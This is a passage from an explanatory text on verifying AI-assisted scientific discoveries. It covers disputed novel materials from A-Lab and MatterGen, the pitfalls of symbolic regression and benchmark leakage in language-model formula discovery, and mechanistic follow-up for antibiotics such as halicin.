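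Databases can also contain the same structure more than once. In *Duplicate Dilemma*, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues discuss a report in *Chemical & Engineering News* that raised this problem for GNoME and for experimental collections. They work for the organisation that runs the Cambridge Structural Database, where researchers had identified 8,343 near-duplicates, or 0.92% of the structures analysed. A duplicate in a list of predictions only inflates the count, but Johnson and colleagues point out that chemists often have good reasons to measure a crystal again.

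Duplicates can also cause leakage when researchers split the data at random. Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues (2025), in *All that structure matches does not glitter*, found that only about 40% of the structures in carbon-24, a widely used test collection, were unique. Exact copies are easy to remove, but it is harder to decide which similar crystals count as the same. Antypov and colleagues measured the distances between experimental structures and found as much variation within accepted structure types as between them, so no single cut-off distance could reproduce chemists' classification.

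### Identifying a powder

A chemist who heats a mixture of powders gets another powder and has to work out what it contains. The usual method is powder X-ray diffraction. Evenly spaced layers of atoms reflect X-rays, and the reflections reinforce one another at angles that satisfy

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength and *d* the spacing of the layers. The result is a pattern of peaks. Their positions depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights on which atoms are where.

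Chemists interpret the pattern using *Rietveld refinement*. They propose a structure, and a program calculates its pattern and adjusts details such as the cell size and the atoms' positions until the calculated peaks match the measured ones as closely as possible. For a mixture, the program also estimates the amount of each compound.

A refinement tests only the structures that the chemist gives it, and different structures can have almost identical patterns. Ordering often adds peaks, but these can be too weak to see if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Iron and cobalt differ by one electron. In two compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, the peaks added by iron–cobalt ordering would have been at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest peak, and the ordered and disordered models fitted equally well.

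### A-Lab's 17 days

A group led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California built A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, to make predicted compounds automatically. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers selected compounds that the Materials Project listed as "theoretical" and placed on the hull or within 10 meV of it.
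2. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and took an eight-minute X-ray scan.
4. Neural networks identified the compounds in the sample, and an automated refinement estimated their amounts.
5. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program proposed a new recipe.

A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, and the original paper reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Among the failures, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that DFT places 120 meV above the hull. The target had only appeared to be stable because the calculations underestimated the stability of LaMnO₃.

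In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They discuss 43 compounds because Szymanski and colleagues had made two more by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. Szymanski and colleagues had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of those 36.

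| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit to the measured pattern was very poor | 18 |
| The fitted structure was not the predicted one | 8 |
| There was no evidence of the predicted ordering | 24 |
| The ICSD already contained the compound | 3 |

The conclusion that two thirds of the compounds were probably known disordered materials is based on the 24 cases without evidence of ordering. A-Lab's way of choosing targets made such cases likely, because the Materials Project contains no disordered structures. A known disordered compound can appear there only as an ordered version, labelled theoretical.

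### Why a good fit is not enough

Leeman and colleagues' central argument is that a good fit to the hoped-for structure does not establish a discovery until the chemist has ruled out known compounds. The reason is easiest to see with odds:

odds after the measurement = odds before × (chance of this pattern if the compound is new) / (chance of this pattern if it is a known one).

If the new compound and the known one would produce the same pattern, the fraction equals 1 and the measurement does not change the odds between them. These odds usually favour the known compound, because chemists have already made it from similar ingredients. The fit may still rule out other possibilities, such as unreacted ingredients.

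Five of A-Lab's targets were oxides of lead and antimony with a third metal. Chemists had described disordered versions of them in the 1980s. For the one containing tin, the predicted and known structures have almost identical patterns, since tin and antimony also differ by only one electron. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern using the known compound and some tin oxide. (These compounds are relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.)

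In other cases X-rays could tell the difference. Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two compounds that the researchers had obtained by reheating samples. The measured unit cell was 4.203 ångströms wide, and the usual copper X-ray source has a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms. If magnesium and nickel were ordered as predicted, layers one cell-width apart would give a peak at

sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.203) ≈ 0.183, so 2θ ≈ 21.1°.

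In the disordered structure, the layers halfway between have the same average composition as the others, and their reflections cancel this peak. The peak was missing from the measured pattern. The cell size, 4.203 ångströms, also fits a mixture of magnesium oxide (4.214) and nickel oxide (4.172). If cell size changes linearly with composition, it corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% implied by the formula Mg₃NiO₄. Chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

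Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the patterns for their own refinements from the published figures because they did not have the raw measurements. They do not claim that their fits are definitive. This limitation matters less for the missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄ than for samples that may contain three or four compounds.

### The reply and the correction

Ceder responded to the first criticisms in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the results. He granted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (Chemistry World, 2024). This is a fair defence of A-Lab as engineering, and Leeman and colleagues also praised the robotics. But it does not support the claim that the materials were new, which depends on identifying the products correctly.

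*Nature* published a correction in January 2026. In this *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets and 40 reported successes. After refining the patterns by hand, they upheld 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in Leeman and colleagues' table.)

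The correction settles much of the argument about novelty, because the revised paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. A few of the compounds might still have been new, but A-Lab's record no longer supports the claim that it discovered 41 materials. The original figure still circulates, for example in the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*.

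Researchers still dispute how many of its targets A-Lab made, partly because they disagree about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, since databases can only list ordered structures. Leeman and colleagues regard the disordered version as a different material, usually a known one, so they don't think making it confirms the prediction of an ordered crystal.

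The rest of the disagreement is about what the samples contained. Szymanski and colleagues report that, for each of the 36, they could fit the X-ray pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. They also tested whether known compounds other than the target could explain the peaks. This answers some of the complaints about poor fits. But because a disordered version counts as the target, the test does not rule out the known disordered compounds that Leeman and colleagues think A-Lab made. When the ordered and disordered versions have nearly the same X-ray pattern, chemists cannot tell them apart by analyzing the same scans further. They would have to measure the samples another way, for instance with neutrons, which can often distinguish elements that look similar in X-ray scans.

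### MatterGen's showcase compound

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures designed to have a requested property, such as a given stiffness. In 2025 Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft reported making one of the materials it predicted, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. They acknowledged that the sample was disordered, with the two metals sharing sites in the crystal. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample was a known material.

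Chemists first reported an oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971, and published its structure in 1972. Both this oxide and the MatterGen compound have the structure of rutile, a common titanium oxide. Their published structures look different only because one is rotated by 90 degrees relative to the other. After rotation, the oxygen positions agree within the uncertainty of the measurements, and the dimensions of the unit cells differ by less than 1%. The 1972 structure was in the reference data that Microsoft's researchers used to check whether predictions were new, and MatterGen's training data included three ordered versions of it.

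Juelsholt also found that the original refinement treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, which weakens the peaks, and a refinement allows for this with "displacement parameters". In the published fit these were exactly zero. The error affects the estimated composition, because changing the amounts of tantalum and chromium on a site also changes the heights of the peaks.

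Juelsholt refitted the data with realistic atomic vibrations and found that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms in the main compound, compared with the one third that Zeni and colleagues had reported and the one half in the known compound. The new fit also raised the estimate of chromium oxide from 2% to 10% of the sample by weight, which accounts for some of the chromium missing from the main compound.

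The evidence for the structure is stronger than the evidence for the exact composition. To get realistic vibrations, Juelsholt had to assume a correction for an instrument whose details were not available, and he recommends measuring the sample again. However, the estimated tantalum share did not depend much on the size of the vibrations, and was still 41% with much smaller ones.

Nobody had reported the exact one-to-two composition before, but chemists disagree about whether a new ratio in a known solid solution counts as a new material. Juelsholt would count one as new if its properties were better. Zeni and colleagues measured a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 169 gigapascals for the one-to-two composition, compared with 181 for the known one-to-one compound.

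*Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes that the procedure MatterGen's developers used was already designed to match ordered structures with disordered ones. According to Antypov and colleagues, the compound passed a standard program's test for a new composition but failed its test for a new structural framework, so whether it counted as new depended on which kind of novelty the researchers meant. Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. He found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, apart from some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had themselves identified as probably disordered.

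### Trying 34 predictions

To find out how often database predictions come true, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 three-element compounds. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap, and reheated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. For each X-ray pattern, they compared the predicted structure with disordered versions and with other known compounds.

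Only eight of the 34 formed an ordered compound of the right composition, and two of these did not have the predicted structure. Ten formed a disordered version, although in three of those cases the researchers could not rule out the ordered one from the X-ray data. One formed another kind of solid solution, 11 separated into several compounds, and four gave results that the researchers could not fully identify. Some of the failures may be due to the method, since a compound that doesn't survive melting might still form in a slower reaction.

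The researchers had screened out known compounds before starting, mainly by the databases' own labels, but a more thorough literature search later found earlier reports of three of the eight compounds. One of them, YSnCu, was in the ICSD even though the Materials Project labelled it theoretical. A 1974 paper had mentioned the composition YCoSi₃ without giving its structure. By the strictest standard, three compounds were new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si.

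Di Gianluca and colleagues compare their results with earlier attempts, including those of the Gautier, Narayan and Prein teams. The table uses the corrected figures for A-Lab.

| Team | Predictions tried | Formed | Formed and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Szymanski and colleagues (A-Lab) | 57 | 36, counting disordered versions | Disputed |
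| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Gautier and colleagues studied a single family of compounds that chemists understand well, and calculated the competing compounds for each case themselves. The products they obtained in pure form were at least 130 meV below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in Florida. We can probably infer little from their success rate about a database that covers most of the periodic table.

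The Florida experiments also tested Jakob and colleagues' network on compounds that few people, if any, had made when its training data were collected. The network rated 14 of the 34 targets more likely than not to be disordered. None of those 14 formed as an ordered compound, and nine formed a disordered version. This makes the high estimate for GNoME more credible, though the 34 targets came from other databases.

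Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for features that the successful predictions shared. Eleven targets had a predicted chance of disorder below 20%, lay below the hull in one database, and had at least one suitable structure that would not distort spontaneously when its atoms vibrated. All eight successes were among these 11. The rule looks useful, but the researchers derived it from the same 34 results, so it still needs to be tested on new targets.

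### Two materials that were new

Some machine-assisted discoveries have much stronger support. Antypov and colleagues at the University of Liverpool describe two from their own group. In both, a model helped chemists decide where to look, and the chemists then identified what they had made.

For the first, the chemists wanted a solid that conducts lithium ions, for use in batteries. A model trained on known compounds ranked combinations of elements by how likely they were to yield a new compound that chemists could isolate. The top-ranked combination was lithium, silicon, sulphur and chlorine. The chemists chose the ninth, which has iodine in place of chlorine, because they expected the larger difference in size between sulphur and iodine to keep those atoms in order. Calculations then suggested which proportions to try.

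The result was Li₇Si₂S₇I. Its structure has 15 different positions for lithium and was unlike that of any known compound. At room temperature its conductivity exceeds 0.01 siemens per centimetre, an important threshold for solid-state batteries. The measured conductivity agreed with simulations based on this structure, which is evidence for the structure in addition to the good X-ray fit.

The second, Ba₁₀Y₆Ti₄O₂₇, came from a combination of elements that experts had already explored thoroughly. Calculations and a model of material properties led the chemists to try it under a wider range of conditions. They found the first bulk oxide quasicrystal, a solid whose atoms are ordered but never repeat exactly. It has the lowest thermal conductivity recorded for an oxide. No calculation had predicted its structure, because DFT works with a repeating unit cell, which a quasicrystal does not have.

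## Formulas found by machine: symbolic regression

*Symbolic regression* produces equations that scientists can read, unlike a neural network that predicts which crystals will form. In ordinary regression, a scientist picks the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and a computer finds the numbers that fit the data best. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*). It combines variables and constants using operations such as addition, square roots and sines.

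Scientists can compare the resulting formula with known laws and work out what it implies for cases nobody has measured. But a program that tries millions of formulas will find many that fit the data, and at most one of them is the true law.

### How the search works

Many programs use genetic programming, which imitates natural selection:

1. Generate a population of random formulas.
2. Measure how far each formula's predictions are from the data.
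3. Make new formulas by swapping parts between the better ones and changing some parts at random.
4. Repeat many times.

Longer formulas usually fit better because they have more parts to adjust. So the program also counts each formula's parts and reports the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. Researchers call this set the *Pareto front*.

Weng, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Simple descriptor derived from symbolic regression*, used such a search to look for better catalysts for releasing oxygen from water, a step in making hydrogen with electricity. Their catalysts were oxide perovskites, crystals with two kinds of metal site, A and B. The lower the voltage a catalyst needs, the better it is. The researchers made 18 known perovskites, measured their voltages and searched about 43 million candidate formulas. Nine ended up on the front, including these four:

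| Formula for the voltage | Average error (volts) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.751 / t | 0.0286 | 1 |
| 1.554 μ/t + 1.092 | 0.0253 | 3 |
| √(√Q / χ_B + 1.034 + √χ_A) | 0.0232 | 8 |
| √(√Q / χ_B + 1 + 0.34μ + √(μ/t)) | 0.0220 | 12 |

Here *t* describes how well the A atoms fit into the crystal, and μ is the radius of the B atoms divided by that of oxygen. *Q* is the charge on the A atoms, and χ measures how strongly an atom attracts electrons. Weng and colleagues chose the second formula as the best compromise; the most complex one is only 13% more accurate.

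Someone else could reasonably have chosen differently. Bartlett and colleagues favour a more principled rule, minimum description length. It counts the bits needed to write down each formula and its remaining errors, and picks the formula with the smallest total.

### Why a good fit is not enough

The formulas sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, so both would fit a few dozen measurements accurate to 0.001 in that range about equally well. At x = 3, however, sin x is 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5.

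A preference for simple formulas would favour sin x here even if the data came from the cubic. Scientists therefore need other evidence, either about how reliable the program is or about the particular formula.

### Recovering known laws

Researchers can test a program by giving it data that follow a known law and checking whether it returns that law, much as CMS did with the top quark. Success is good evidence only if the program got the law from the data alone.

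In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* that their program had found laws of motion "without any prior knowledge about physics", using measurements of systems such as a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). Hillar and Sommer disputed this in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2012).

The program looked for quantities that stay constant as a system moves, such as its energy. To score a candidate *f*, it compared two numbers for a pair of measured variables *x* and *y*. One was *r*, the measured rate at which *x* changes with *y*. The other was a ratio calculated from *f*. If *f* changes at rate *a* with *x* and at rate *b* with *y*, the published ratio is

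(b + ar) / (a + b/r) = r.

The two numbers are always equal, so every formula gets a perfect score and the score cannot guide a search. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this using Schmidt and Lipson's own data for an oscillating weight.

Since the program had found correct laws, Hillar and Sommer inferred that it must have used a different score, and they worked out a likely one. It has two versions, which differ by a plus or minus sign. With one sign, a system's energy scores well because of Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics, and with the other, the score amounts to Newton's second law. They argued that either way the program already had physics built into its scoring. Their reconstruction also explains why the program found the double pendulum's energy but not its Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy), which such a score could not detect.

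The algebraic case against the published score is hard to dispute, but the rest of the argument depends on a guess about what the program did. The argument is also weaker for the version with the first sign, because for a system with one moving part, that version only requires *f* to stay constant, which anyone looking for a conserved quantity would want. *Science* eventually rejected the comment.

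Researchers can also put the answer into the data. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, report that their program retraced the path from Kepler's laws to Newton's law of gravitation, using real data on planets and binary stars. The data did not include the force on each planet, so they calculated it from the orbit using Newton's second law. For a planet of mass *m* on a circular orbit of radius *R* and period *T*, this gives

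F = 4π²mR / T².

The program then "discovered" this same equation. Its other finding, Kepler's law that T²/R³ is the same for every planet, did come from the observations. Combining the two gives Newton's inverse-square law, but only finding Kepler's law is evidence that the program can find laws in data.

### Programs that have read the textbook

Many newer programs use a large language model to suggest formulas. Researchers usually tested older programs on about 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Language models were almost certainly trained on these equations, so the test suffers from leakage. A model told that the variables are two masses and a distance can reproduce the law of gravitation without using the data.

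In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the error on the Feynman problems fell suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests the model remembered the answer. They built a set of 239 problems whose answers are harder to recall. For 111 of them, they rearranged a Feynman equation to solve for a different variable. For the other 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones, such as a reaction rate that includes kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where *A* is a concentration. Another language model judged whether each answer had the right form, ignoring the values of constants, and agreed with human judges on about 95% of a sample.

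The best score in 2025 was 31.5%, on the rearranged equations. For the invented ones, Shojaee and colleagues report a best score of 28.1%, but only on the 25 materials science problems. The best combination of program and language model solved about 14% of all 128 invented problems.

The results also show that a formula can fit the data well and still have the wrong form. On the materials problems, one combination found formulas that were within 10% at every test point for 88% of the problems, but only 4% of its formulas had the right form.

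Rearranging the equations did not entirely prevent recall. In a kind of null test, Shojaee and colleagues asked models for the formulas without showing them any data, and GPT-4o-mini still got 7% of the rearranged equations right. A comparison in *L2G-SR* (2026) also suggests recall. When researchers simply asked a small model for the rearranged equations, 34% of its formulas were accurate to within 1%, the same as for LLM-SR, a program that searches for formulas with the model's help. On the invented chemistry problems, where there was nothing to remember, the figures were 3% for simply asking and 17% for LLM-SR.

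*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters exponents or operations in 12 laws of physics to get 108 new ones, for example by making a force fall with the cube of distance instead of the square. Each new law appears in three settings (alone, in a simple system and in a complex system), which makes 324 tasks. A model must choose its own experiments in a simulation and work out the law from the results.

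GPT-5 found the right form in 75.9% of the tasks on average, but in only 40.3% of those that combined the hardest laws with the most complex systems. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, averaged 5.8%. Small amounts of measurement noise sharply reduced accuracy. The easiest laws are only one or two changes away from the originals, so a model that has memorized the original can start from a good guess, which might not be possible with a real unknown law.

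### Scores in 2026

Later scores on LLM-SRBench are hard to compare with the 31.5%. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which used GPT-5 as the judge, each method found the right form in less than 10% of cases. Papers from October 2026 mostly report numerical accuracy instead. In *RISR* (2026), LLM-SR matched at best 41% of the invented laws to within 1%, but only 18% to within 0.1%, so many of the formulas that passed the looser test were probably approximations.

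Most of these comparisons used small, freely available models. The strongest models of 2026 may do much better, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.1.

It is also unclear how much language models add. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) compares several approaches on the Feynman equations. PySR, a genetic program that uses no language model, got 92% of its predictions within 10% of the true value. Programs in which a language model wrote the equations got 89% at best, even though the model could have recited them from memory. PySR got 96% when a language model only steered its search. These differences are small compared with the variation between problems.

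### The case for secret formulas

Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) argue in *ERBench* that recovering the true formula is still the best test of a program, as long as nobody can look up the answers. They generated 1,000 formulas and kept them secret. Contestants receive only data and submit the formulas their programs find. The website shuffles the problems and variables for every request and returns only overall scores, so contestants can't work out the answers by trying repeatedly. A formula counts as correct if it matches the true one up to an added or multiplied constant.

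PySR recovered 29% of the secret formulas, another genetic program recovered 5%, and the other three programs recovered none. Kahlmeyer and colleagues did not test any programs based on language models. In a separate test on 40 Feynman equations, PySR had recovered at least 96%. PySR cannot have memorized those equations, so it probably scored lower on the secret formulas because they are harder. On a larger set of Feynman equations, PySR recovered nearly all equations with up to three operations and almost none with more than 13.

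PySR does well when the true law is short, but when the true law is long, it can return a short formula that is wrong. A short formula from PySR is therefore not almost certain to be right, and scientists have to test the formula itself to find out whether it is.

### Predicting outside the data

The sine example suggests comparing the formula with measurements from outside the range the program used. Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate this test with a cooling object. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes matches the data well, but for later times it predicts that the object will become colder than the room. PySR's formula still gives plausible temperatures.

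The new measurements have to be in a range where the candidate formulas disagree. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, these differ by only 0.05%, so slightly noisy data cannot separate them, and the relative difference shrinks further as x grows. At x = 0.1, the first is 0.01 and the second is about −2.3. This is one reason they prefer recovery to extrapolation as a test of programs.

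A formula can also fail spectacularly outside its data. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, searched for a formula for a planet's orbital period, *p*, given the masses of the star and planet (m₁ and m₂) and the distance between them (*d*). The correct answer is Kepler's third law in its general form:

p = √(4π²d³ / G(m₁ + m₂)).

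From data on the Sun's planets and others, the search produced two candidates that look fairly similar:

- p = √(0.1319 d³/m₁)
- p = √(m₁²m₂³/d + 0.1319 d³/m₁)

The first formula was off by at most 8% on the data, and the second by at most 16%. Cornelio and colleagues then compared both with Kepler's law over a wider range of masses and distances. The first was always within about 0.5% of the law's value, but the second was off by more than 550 times the correct value.

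### Units and symmetries

Checking the units would also have cast doubt on the second candidate. Its first term has units of mass⁵/length and its second has units of length³/mass. They can be added only if hidden constants convert both to the same units, and nothing suggests that they do.

Symmetries provide similar checks. For example, the force between two particles in empty space should not change if someone moves both a metre to the left.

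Many researchers now build such requirements into the search, which greatly reduces the number of formulas to try. In *Robust learning from noisy, incomplete, high-dimensional experimental data* (2021), Reinbold, Kageorge and colleagues found that doing so let them obtain an accurate model of a real, weakly turbulent flow. But if the search allows only formulas with consistent units, the fact that a result has them is no longer evidence for it.

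A formula can also pass these checks without adding anything new. Xia and Zhang applied their program to a fluid heated from below. Engineers describe how well such a fluid carries heat by the Nusselt number, Nu, and how strongly buoyancy drives it by the Rayleigh number, Ra. The program found that a quantity they call "previously overlooked", αΔT, gives a simpler law:

log(Nu · αΔT) = ⅓ log(Ra · (αΔT)³) − 1.2.

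All the quantities are free of units, so the equation passes the check. But the right-hand side contains ⅓ log (αΔT)³, which equals log αΔT and cancels the same term on the left. This leaves log Nu = ⅓ log Ra − 1.2, in which Nu grows as the cube root of Ra, the classical law that Xia and Zhang cite. Multiplying both sides by a widely varying quantity adds no physics, though it can make scattered points look closer to a line.

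### Deriving a formula from accepted theory

AI-Descartes adds a stricter check. Scientists write down the accepted theory as axioms, and an automated theorem prover tries to derive each candidate formula from them. For Kepler's law, the axioms include Newton's law of gravitation and the balance between gravity and centrifugal force. If the prover shows that a formula does not follow from the axioms, the system measures how far it is from one that does.

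Cornelio and colleagues tried this on three known laws. For Kepler's law, some of the formulas the search found were close, but none could be derived exactly because their constants were slightly off or they left out a mass. For Langmuir's equation, which describes how a gas sticks to a surface, the prover derived one of the candidates. For the slowing of moving clocks in Einstein's theory of relativity, the search did not find the correct formula, but the system identified the candidate that generalised best.

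The clock example also shows the limits of this check. Cornelio and colleagues tried both Newtonian and relativistic axioms, and the relativistic ones explained the data better. If a physicist had used only the Newtonian axioms, the correct formula would have failed the check. Because a derivation can only support formulas that follow from what scientists already believe, it can't confirm formulas that contradict those beliefs, which would be the most important discoveries.

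### Making new catalysts

A new experiment can test a formula without relying on existing theory. Weng and colleagues' formula implies that the best perovskites have a small μ/t, which means large A atoms and small B atoms. They calculated μ/t for 3,545 possible compositions and tried to make 13 with low values. Eight contained impurities, but four of the five pure ones needed a lower voltage than BSCF, a well-known catalyst.

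The individual results support the formula better than the number of successes does. BSCF has a μ/t of 0.361. Of the four materials that beat it, three had lower values and one had the same value. The material that did not beat it had a higher value, 0.374. So the formula was right about which material was better in all four cases where it predicted a difference.

The experiment could also distinguish between formulas that fit the original data almost equally well. The average errors of the second and third formulas in the table differ by only 0.002 volts on the original materials, but for the new material with the lowest μ/t, 0.315, the formulas predict 1.58 and 1.65 volts respectively. Weng and colleagues report that the new materials followed the μ/t trend, which favours the second formula. But when they added the new results and repeated the search, most of the formulas near the front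 stayed there.

The experiment also doesn't show that μ/t is what makes these catalysts good. Two of the four successful materials contain caesium, which also increases the charge on the B atoms, and other chemists had found that a higher charge can improve activity. On another laboratory's data, μ/t did about as well as an older rule based on the B atoms' electrons; both had an average error of 0.021 volts. μ/t is probably best seen as a useful rule of thumb, whose main advantage is that chemists can calculate it easily before making anything. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression*, have since reported formulas for the same reaction that are simpler and more accurate than earlier ones.

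### Forces in a dusty plasma

Emory University (2025) described a study by its physicists as one of relatively few in which AI had discovered new physical laws. For the study, whose preprint is titled *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) filmed tiny plastic spheres floating in a dusty plasma, an ionised gas containing solid particles. The spheres repel one another, but the gas flowing past them makes the forces *non-reciprocal*, meaning that the force one sphere exerts on another need not equal the force in return.

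The physicists trained three neural networks together, one for the forces between particles, one for the surroundings and one for drag, and built in the symmetries they expected. They then fitted a standard formula for electrical repulsion to the forces the first network had learned, instead of using symbolic regression.

In five experiments with 9 to 18 particles, the model explained more than 99% of the variation in the particles' acceleration on held-out data. As Yu and colleagues point out, this shows only that the *sum* of the three forces is right, because an error in one network could cancel an error in another.

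They therefore estimated each particle's mass in two ways. The first used drag to infer the particle's diameter, and from that its mass. The second used the forces between particles. Two particles at the same height push each other equally hard, so the heavier one accelerates less. The two estimates agreed well, which would be unlikely if the model had failed to separate drag from repulsion. However, both estimates came from the same recordings, so the comparison was not a held-out experiment.

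Standard theory predicts that a particle's electric charge grows as its mass to the power ⅓, but the fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. Yu and colleagues could not explain this, since collisions in the gas should push the power below ⅓. To check whether their method had created the effect, they ran it on simulated particles that obeyed the standard theory, and it recovered the charges correctly. The simulation did reveal a distortion in the distance over which the repulsion fades, which came out 35% shorter when the simulation included the effect of the flowing gas.

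In a new experiment from the same laboratory, Shu, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed clusters of 2, 3, 7 and 18 particles (*Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*). The clusters spent most of their time in an orderly, rotating pattern but occasionally "melted" in a burst of motion. In simulations, adding non-reciprocal forces produced similar bursts, while adding random noise only made the particles jitter more.

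This is good evidence that non-reciprocal forces matter, but other physicists had predicted and measured such forces before any neural network was involved. The experiment did not test the relation between charge and mass, because Shu and colleagues used nearly identical particles in each cluster. Testing it would require particles of different sizes, with charges measured independently of the model.

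## Testing why a prediction is right: drugs and biology

A compound can kill bacteria in a way its discoverers did not suspect, just as a formula can fit its data for the wrong reason. Biologists check for this with *mechanistic follow-up* experiments, which test the proposed cause of a result as well as the result itself.

Suppose a model predicts that a compound will stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and it does. Repeating the experiment elsewhere would guard against a contaminated dish or a mislabelled bottle. In mechanistic follow-up, researchers would propose a cause, such as the compound blocking a particular protein, and look for other effects that cause should have.

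This is also different from explaining the model. The biotechnology news outlet GEN describes antibiotic researchers who built models to show which parts of a molecule mattered for its activity. Such an explanation shows what the model relied on, not what affects the bacterium. If most antibiotics in the training data happen to contain a certain ring of atoms, the model may rely on that ring, and the explanation may correctly single it out, even if the ring does nothing to bacteria.

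### Several chances to be wrong

A proposed cause is useful because it implies further predictions that could prove wrong. If a drug works by blocking a certain protein, bacteria with an altered version of the protein may survive the drug, and bacteria that make less of the protein should usually die at lower doses. CMS physicists reasoned similarly when they checked whether an excess had the combination of features expected of a top quark.

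Suppose a bacterium needs 300 proteins to survive, and a model predicts that a drug targets a particular one of them. If the prediction is no better than a random guess, the odds that it is right are 1 to 299. An experiment gives the predicted result 80% of the time if the target is right and 4% of the time if it is wrong. A success multiplies the odds by 20, to about 1 to 15. A second success with a different experiment raises them to about 4 to 3, and a third to 27 to 1. A failure would divide the odds by almost 5.

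The multiplication is valid only if the experiments have different weaknesses.

Biologists can think of a plausible cause for almost any result once they have seen it, so only experiments done after a cause is proposed should count as evidence for it. The cause must also be specific enough for an experiment to disprove, and "it damages the membrane" often is not.

Knowing a drug's mechanism is most useful early on, when direct tests in patients are still years away. If a compound has only killed bacteria in a dish, its mechanism helps researchers judge whether it is likely to be safe and how to improve it. Doctors can use a drug without knowing its mechanism if they can see that it works in patients, as they did with aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain.

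### Halicin

Halicin, announced in 2020, is probably the best-known antibiotic found with machine learning. Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT trained a neural network on molecules they had tested against *E. coli*. *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design* reports that the training set had 2,560 compounds, of which 120 (about 5%) were active.

The network then ranked 6,111 compounds from a library of drugs and drug candidates. The researchers tested the 99 top-ranked compounds, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with 2 of the 63 lowest-ranked. The hit rate had risen about tenfold, though some of the hits were probably easy because they resembled known antibiotics. The group also searched 107 million compounds in another database and tested 23 of them. Eight worked, all structurally unlike known antibiotics, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence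 and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*.

The network predicted only whether a molecule would work, so the researchers had to find out how halicin worked. Biologists often start by breeding resistant bacteria and looking for the mutations that protect them, but *E. coli* did not become resistant to halicin in 30 days. Other experiments suggested that halicin destroys the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria use as a source of energy. The researchers also found that halicin's strength depended on the acidity of its surroundings, as this explanation predicts.

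*Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that two older antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, have a nitro group on a five-membered ring, as halicin does. Bacterial enzymes have to alter that group before either drug works. Halicin could do some of its damage in the same way, and the acidity experiment would not rule this out.

### Enterololin: predicting the target

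Stokes later moved to McMaster University in Canada, where his group found enterololin, which kills a type of *E. coli* associated with Crohn's disease. The group found it by screening about 11,000 molecules in the laboratory, and used machine learning only afterwards, to predict its target.

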